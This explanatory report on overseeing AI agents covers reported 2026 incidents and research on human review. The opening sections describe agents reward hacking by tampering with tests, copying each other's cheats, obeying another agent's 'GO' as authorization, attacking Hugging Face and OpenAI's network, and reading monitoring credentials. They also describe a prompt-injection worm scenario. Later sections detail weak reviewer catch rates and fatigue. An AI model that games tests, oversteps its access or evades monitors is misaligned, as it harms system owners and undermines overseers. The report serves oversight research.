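About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

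Investigators estimated that 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began took part in it, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. This doesn't prove that the board persuaded them, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out.

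An experiment can separate the two explanations by giving similar agents different things to read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each fixed in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to abort and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

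Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of these agents cheated anyway. A person can block a dangerous action, but some agents that read about the blocked attempt may try it themselves. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

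Early warnings worked much better than late ones. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Someone watching a single agent would see one bad submission and have no reason to suspect a neighbor's influence. The cheating did not always last, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

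Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents also had an unusually strong reason to copy, since no honest solution could pass. But real work also includes broken and impossible tasks. OpenAI's security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

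### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions when one could have happened, and incident reports don't reliably provide either. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action online in 122 attempts, or about one for every six attempts. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even though Mythos 5 features in both. AISI gave its agents internet access and counted less serious actions, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 runs include some in which the isolation may have worked perfectly.

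The number of known failures depends on what people find and choose to disclose. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts containing the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Google knew about its three intrusions in July but did not disclose them until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki only after Reuters reported it, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes. The OpenClaw case is public because Yue chose to post about it, and nobody knows how many other users had an agent lose an instruction and did not report it.

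Even an accurate rate from these tests would not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and instructions. But people use agents far more often than companies test them, so a much lower rate could still produce many incidents.

### From small failures to catastrophe

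The damage so far has mostly been stolen credentials, copied data and deleted records. The argument that failures like these could become catastrophic depends on agents that pursue a task using access they should not have, share what they find, get into the systems people use to control them, and keep operating when people try to stop them. Such agents need not want to hurt anyone, but if they could also reach something like a power grid, the harm could be enormous.

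After attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own network. Axios reports that they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. In a separate test run, another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential for itself. Stopping an agent therefore does not necessarily remove the access it gained.

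The agents in that incident all belonged to one company, but the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, describes how the problem could spread further. An attacker can already hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. OpenAI's agents left instructions for other agents, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if personal assistants did the same through email and shared documents, the result could be a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, suggests that training agents to work in teams may have taught them to comply with other agents in general, including misbehaving ones. If so, that training could also help a worm spread. None of the 2026 incidents described here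 involved such a worm.

Several other steps are missing from these incidents. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out of its test environment, trying to evade oversight or pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. Defense One (2026) reports that investigators of the OpenAI incident concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how to get the highest possible score. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access for the group, which was the closest thing to a new goal. No one died, and no essential service failed.

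Experts disagree about how reassuring this is. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic's newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, is more worried. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be as capable as those involved. Anyone could then run such a model without a company's monitors.

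The biggest unknown is whether people could still stop the agents in time. OpenAI began shutting down its test runs on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. More capable agents could do far more damage without resisting shutdown if they finished before anyone noticed.

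## How often do people catch an agent's dangerous actions?

An approval prompt could have stopped several of the 2026 incidents, but only if the person reading it had noticed that something was wrong. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions they refuse. In recent studies, people caught from about one in seven dangerous actions to about three in five. The rate seems to depend a good deal on what the person sees and how rare the danger is.

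### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The lowest figure comes from the experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that Auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured.

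Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything harmful. The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

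The testers also added very little to the check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, so requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How well the result applies to real work

The testers had little reason to be careful because they would lose nothing by approving a dangerous command, whereas an engineer who approves the deletion of a live database may have to rebuild it. Some testers may also have realized that a command in a test environment could do no real harm. The 13.6% could therefore be too low for people guarding their own work.

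The stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the rate fell later. Tiredness may not fully explain the fall either, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in that group.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that the automated check makes more useful. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands each reviewer refused. Willison, an independent programmer, agrees that constant prompts wear people down, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

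Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of Auto mode sessions. These people were working on their own projects, so the higher rate under manual approval makes it less likely that low stakes alone caused the poor result in the experiment. However, the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and people who chose different modes may have been doing different work.

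Another limitation is that the experiment tested only one kind of prompt, a command presented for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than any other common format. The text of a command also may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents.

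### People can do better

An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused these seven 59.6% of the time.

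Even that figure may understate how well they did. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and only 4 of the 34 refused it. Excluding the call raises the rate to 68%. The rate was 79% for a public post announcing that the user was traveling.

Yan's participants had nothing real at stake either, so low stakes can't fully explain Anthropic's 13.6%. Two differences between the experiments probably matter more. First, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Second, more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Dangerous actions are rare in real work too, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect.

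People also miss mistakes in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

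Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor safeguard. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the fault. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to spot. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94% of the developers failed to detect it during a task of about five hours.

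### Why people scrutinize plans more than actions

In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual actions. Actions are much more common than plans, so these percentages exaggerate the difference. At these rates, a session with one plan and 13 approval prompts would on average produce as many refused actions as refused plans.

Even so, a plan is probably easier to review well. An engineer at our web shop may not know exactly what a long shell command does, but knows that nobody asked for the new sales tax calculation in the plan. Rejecting a plan also changes the direction of the work, while refusing one command may only lead the agent to try another way of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems let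 users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that some developers already put more effort into planning so that they can supervise the agent less later. They listed what the agent should not do as well as its goals, and some had several agents draft the plan so that disagreements would expose its weak points.

An agent may not follow its plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. But a plan to "clear the test data" would read the same whether the agent later connected to the test database or the live one. Reviewing the plan can catch a bad goal or a task that is too broad, but catching the wrong database requires a check closer to the action.

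That check may work better when people can see an action's effects. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and two other kinds of action without close review. The diffs may have helped, or careful developers may both inspect diffs and review such actions closely.

### Why attention fails

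Approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many approval prompts, is the most obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. It doesn't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, unless they were already in the habit of clicking "yes". Fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically.

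Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion when it is wrong, can affect even the first approval prompt of the day. An approval prompt is a suggestion because the agent has already chosen the action and the user only has to agree. In studies of a web-browsing agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

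A reviewer may also lack situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what it implies. Suppose the web shop's engineer comes back from a meeting to find a request to delete a table of old orders. Deleting it is safe if the agent copied the table 20 steps ago and disastrous if it didn't, but the request may not show whether it did. Catching up takes time, because agents write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an adult reader.

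Over a longer period, people may lose the skill they need to step in, and a break can't restore it the way it can relieve fatigue. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle its failures while taking over the routine work that keeps them in practice. As the system improves, its operators have had less practice by the time it fails.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

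In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current agents make the problem worse.

Dangerous actions are hard to catch because a busy user has to supervise the agent from a stream of text too long to read, and so falls back on quick judgments. As users delegate more, they also get less practice at the underlying work and at questioning what they read, which makes them less able to judge the agent's next action.

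Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the decline. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training may produce more of them, which would make careful review even less likely. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference when setting permissions, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

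More skilled programmers seem to catch more faults. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If using agents erodes programming skill, catch rates should fall.

The evidence that supervising agents erodes that skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty", but in their experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing faults than people with less. A study that followed the same developers for a year or two would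 be a much better test.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent expects the person to authorize actions as a long task unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a system more merely because it offers one. Better logs also can't give a tired reviewer a rest.
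- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human approval would inherit the mistakes of inattentive reviewers.

The reply about adaptation is the least certain, because people may learn which actions to check. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before giving them three more, and the share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

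### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. For example, a user might have to write down a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related changes together instead of one at a time. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, using a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the work, and removing productivity targets that discourage careful review.

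Another proposal is to plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work and check whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's dangerous command was effectively a canary, and it revealed a problem that the approval records could not. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

Canaries might need to be frequent to keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came immediately after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second sample is very small, but the difference suggests that people may not stay alert for long after seeing a failure.

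Most of these remedies are untested on people supervising agents, and letting users set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts had disappointing results when Yan tested it with 35 people. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sharing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that the system asked them about, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action.

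Overall, the rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but they blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% when people had to approve every action. The reason is unclear, and the comparison wasn't fully randomized because some later recruits went straight into the rules group. People reported feeling about equally in control under both systems, so they would be unlikely to notice that the rules protected them less.

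### What better interfaces change

Many users would like to review less often. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. But these preferences don't show whether people catch more errors.

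Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used an existing interface that lists the agent's steps and shows screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

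In the second study, people spotted 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the summaries, but it suggests that a neat diagram of the process can make a wrong answer look more convincing.

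The third study added the checklist and links to the evidence to the original interface. People who correctly identified a wrong answer did so about 40 seconds faster with these additions (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation). The effect on overall accuracy was small (*g* = 0.18), and the reported figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were considerably more confident with the new interface (*g* = 0.85). The study had only 12 participants, so all of these estimates are very uncertain.

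A person supervising several agents must also decide which one to look at. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which helps a developer divide the work, keeps a log of each agent and shows on one screen which agents are waiting for help. Sixteen developers used it for one set of six programming tasks and worked without it on another set.

| Study and measure | Ordinary interface | New interface |
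|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Long and colleagues: tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
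| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

With ParallelPilot, developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at a time. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them, but their sense of control and their success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly. One participant preferred the ordinary setup partly because they were "not thinking as hard" with ParallelPilot.

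Developers in the study were not asked to review the code, so it doesn't measure whether they caught more or fewer mistakes. This matters because a tool like ParallelPilot makes it practical to give each person more agents. A company under pressure to move faster would see the extra output immediately, but it might not discover that people were catching fewer mistakes until something went wrong.

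## How can one calculate how much review is enough?

A reviewer who misses most dangerous actions can still be worth paying if the possible loss is large and the review is cheap. Calculating whether a review is worth its cost requires the probability that an action causes harm, the size of the loss, the reviewer's catch rate and the cost of the review.

### The break-even rule

Reviewing an action is worth the cost if

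catch rate × probability of harm × loss > cost of review.

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. As an illustration, suppose the web shop's agent asks to run a database command that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $5. An engineer spends 15 seconds reviewing the request, which costs $0.42 at $100 an hour.

The review is worth doing if the engineer's catch rate is above 8.3%. At the 13.6% rate that Anthropic measured, the review prevents $0.68 of expected loss, which is more than it costs. If fatigue lowers the rate to 5%, as it was after 50 or more prompts, the review prevents only $0.25 and costs more than it saves.

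A one-minute review costs $1.67, but it is better value than the 15-second glance if it catches more than about 39% of dangerous commands. That seems achievable when the request is easy to understand, since the people in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of unwanted actions.

The rule leaves out the cost of refusing safe commands. If the engineer refused 3% of them and each refusal wasted $10 of work, the average cost of a review would rise by $0.30, to $0.72, and the 15-second glance would cost more than it saved even at 13.6%.

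It also can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A 13.6% catch rate lowers the expected loss only from $5 to $4.32, so a review can be worth its cost and still leave most of the expected loss.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version of the rule for software that reads financial documents. Let *q* be the probability that an item is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of review and *r* the probability that an item is still wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile exactly when

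*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

If one reviewed item in 5,000 is still wrong, review cannot improve the work of an agent that makes an error once in 10,000 items, however cheap the review is. The error probability above which review is worthwhile also depends on how much an error would cost, so a company shouldn't use the same confidence cutoff for every action when deciding which ones need a person.

### Do reviewers follow the rule?

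*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer in 540 sessions. The reviewer was told that a full check would take 27 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything near that rate. At an error rate of 5%, where the expected time was nearly the same either way, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. The test used a single AI model and is not evidence about people.

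People may make a similar calculation less explicitly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a trade-off that can be rational for a reviewer if the consequences of a missed fault seem remote. The reviewer spends the time now, while the loss may come months later and fall on someone else. In research the book cites, people checked AI output more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

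The cost of review also depends on what other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a queue of tasks, where time spent on one AI draft delays everything behind it. In this model, the busier the reviewer, the riskier a draft has to look before checking it is worthwhile. At the web shop, a delay cost of $0.30 per review would make review no longer worthwhile at a 13.6% catch rate. Competition can affect the calculation because a company racing a rival assigns a higher cost to delay.

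### Errors that build on one another

The break-even rule treats each action separately, but an agent can repeat an error or base later work on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a prompt injection, hidden text instructing it to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would have placed one bad order.

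Their model finds the share of actions, *a*, that should go ahead without review. Reviewing one action costs *c*. An unreviewed action causes expected harm *h*, and *β* measures how strongly errors build on one another. The expected cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

The first term is the cost of reviewing the remaining actions. The second is the harm from the unreviewed actions, which grows faster than *a* because an error in one can affect others.

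At the lowest point of this curve, its slope is zero:

−*c* + *h* + 2*βha* = 0, so *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*).

If *h* is 0.3*c* and *β* is 1.5, the best share is 0.7/0.9, or 78%. The company should review the other 22%.

The formula gives an answer between 0 and 1 only if *h* is less than *c* but greater than *c*/(1 + 2*β*). With *β* at 1.5, the expected harm must be between a quarter of the review cost and the full cost. Above that range, the cheapest choice is to review everything, and below it, to review nothing. If errors don't build on one another (*β* = 0), the cheapest choice is to review everything when *h* is larger than *c* and nothing when it is smaller.

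The best share is sensitive to the inputs. Raising *h* from 0.3*c* to a third of *c* lowers the best share from 78% to 67%, and at 0.8*c* it falls to 8%. The total cost can be much less sensitive. In the 78% example, it is 0.73*c* per action, compared with 0.75*c* for no review and *c* for full review. Going from full review to none therefore saves 0.25*c* per action, and using the best share saves only another 0.02*c*.

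The model also assumes that reviewers catch everything. In the same example, the last action to lose its review adds 1.2*c* of expected harm, including its effect on other actions, so a review that costs *c* is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 83% of that harm. With a catch rate of 13.6%, having no review would give the lowest total cost.

A company also has no reason to pick the actions it reviews at random, though the single share implies that it does. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate share for each class of action. The law requires a person to review every action in some classes, and the number of available reviewers limits how many actions can be reviewed in total.

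They apply similar reasoning to agents that delegate to other agents. If each handover loses 3% of what the user intended, about 14% is lost after five handovers and 26% after ten. They recommend giving each agent no more authority than the one before it, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding late in the chain.

To limit total spending, they borrow the Gordon–Loeb result from information security. Under that result's assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on preventing it. For the web shop's command, the limit would be $1.84, or 66 seconds of the engineer's time. The assumptions concern how quickly extra spending reduces the risk, and human review may not fit them.

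Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters of their cost function. To estimate them, a company would need records of what its agents did, which actions people reviewed and which errors led to others. Until it has those records, the model is more useful for showing what matters than for setting an exact share of actions to review.

### When reviewing more catches less

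So far the catch rate has been a fixed number, but it can fall as the workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a system that chooses between letting an action proceed and escalation, which means passing the action to a person for a decision. A reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called their capacity. After that, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

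max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity).

In other words, reliability falls by two percentage points with each extra review until it reaches 20%.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, a few of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and one person, whose capacity is 25, reviews them all. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25. Reliability then declines to 20% over the next 40 reviews and stays there for the last 135. On average, the reviewer catches about 38% of the dangerous actions.

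Now suppose an automated filter passes only 40 actions to the reviewer, including 90% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer's average reliability over 40 reviews is 94%, so together they catch about 85% of all dangerous actions. The filter lets one in ten dangerous actions through unreviewed, but a reviewer exhausted by checking everything would miss many more. Even if the 40 actions included only about 40% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would catch as many as by reviewing everything.

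Dividing the work would also help. In this model, eight people reviewing 25 actions each would catch everything, and at 15 seconds per review their combined time would still be 50 minutes.

The break-even rule leaves out the cost of fatigue. Once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra review makes every later one two percentage points less reliable. With the web shop's expected loss of $5 per command, this lowers the value of each later review by $0.10. If ten reviews remain, the extra review costs $1.00 in lost reliability plus $0.42 in time. Removing prompts for harmless commands can therefore improve safety as well as convenience.

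Turan simulated this with 125 programming-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult to judge, and an AI model that scored their risk.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share of actions to escalate was below 100% in every case, but still well over half because the AI model's scores were a poor guide to which actions were safe. A company with a weak filter may need to escalate most actions even though its reviewers will tire.

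Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the result that escalating everything does worse follows largely from that assumption. The curve also starts too high, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. If a fresh reviewer caught 17% of dangerous actions, as reviewers did early in Anthropic's sessions, the filter example would catch at most about 15% overall. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because a filter makes dangerous actions more common among those a person sees, which may help them stay alert.

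Another difficulty is deciding what counts as dangerous. Turan was the only person who labeled the actions, and then had an AI model label them in the roles of three different reviewers. The model rated 87 of the 125 actions safe in the most relaxed role and 45 in the cautious one. Agreement among the three roles was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). Disagreement about how much risk to accept may therefore explain part of an apparently low catch rate.

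### Working back from a required standard

A company may have to meet a fixed standard instead of minimizing its costs. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of work that people must review to reach one. In the main example, an agent gets 55% of its tasks right, the target is 80%, and reviewers correct 65% of the errors in the work they see. The minimum share is

(0.80 − 0.55)/((1 − 0.55) × 0.65) = 0.85.

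People must therefore review about 85% of the work. Reviewing all of it would raise quality to 84%, so these reviewers could not reach a target of 90%. The company would need a better agent, better reviewers or easier tasks. If the reviewers corrected only 13.6% of errors, full review would raise quality to 61%.

A lower catch rate is a reason to review less under the break-even rule, because each review achieves less, but a reason to review more under a fixed standard, until the standard becomes unreachable. *READY or Not* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Of the 496 policies it tested, 311 then sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

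Azevedo also warns against judging an agent by work that people have already corrected. If an agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, the finished work is 90% correct. A manager who sees only the finished work may decide the agent needs less review, and quality will fall back toward 67%. A company can avoid this by recording results before and after correction.

Azevedo derives a formula for dividing limited review time that allocates the largest amount of supervised work to tasks where the agent succeeds about 75% of the time. Reviewers rarely find errors in work the agent does very well, and they have to redo much of the work it does badly. However, the formula counts every error equally, so a company that followed it could spend its reviewers' time on common, minor mistakes and neglect a rare command that might delete the live database.

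The same framework estimates how long an agent can work before someone needs to step in. The estimate is the margin above the required standard divided by the rate at which quality is falling. In a reconstructed software project, the best achievable quality was 0.86 and the target was 0.75. After an allowance of 0.046 for the project's complexity, the margin was 0.064. Quality was falling by 0.012 per period, so the agent could work for about 5.3 periods. Azevedo tested the theory on simulations built from its own assumptions, and the formula still overestimated the time by about 20%.

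### When to review during a long task

If a person can review a long task only a few times, it matters when those reviews happen. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models an agent that builds something in stages and drifts further from what the user wants the longer it works alone. If reviews took no time, the best schedule would space them almost evenly. But later reviews take longer because there is more to read, so the gaps between reviews should start short and then stay the same or grow. If reading time rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very beginning.

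They tested six schedules on two tasks with ten stages each. In one task, an agent wrote the related-work section for each of 40 research papers, and in the other it built 10 web pages. AI models stood in for the human reviewers and judged the results.

| Stages reviewed | Writing: quality (1–10) | Writing: tokens read | Web pages: quality (1–10) | Web pages: assumed review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
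| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any review was better than none. For the writing task, the five schedules with reviews produced nearly the same quality, but leaving all the reviews until late required 60% more reading than reviewing at stages 1, 4 and 9. For the web pages, a schedule with widening gaps scored highest, but another with widening gaps scored lower than nearly even spacing. The results support starting reviews early more clearly than any particular pattern of gaps.

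This supports having people review an agent's plan, which is short and comes before most of the work. But Luo and Ding measured how well the result matched the user's wishes, and their model assumes that a later review can repair earlier mistakes, which isn't true of irreversible actions. If the web shop's agent is due to email every customer at stage 9, someone has to check the email before it goes out, even if the ideal schedule has no review at that stage.

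### Letting the agent ask

A schedule fixed in advance can't respond to risks that appear during the work. The agent could instead ask for help when it reaches a risky step. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The agent's original action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can correct or stop it.

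In the main version, both players receive the same score. They lose many points for an unsafe action and a few whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. They therefore waste points if the agent always asks, and risk the larger penalty if it never does.

Overman and Bayati prove two main results. The first applies to a Markov potential game, in which one shared function captures how each player's own choices change that player's expected score. If the human also gains no separate benefit from being asked more often, then whenever the agent does better by acting alone at some step instead of asking, the human does no worse. This is true almost by definition when both players have the same score.

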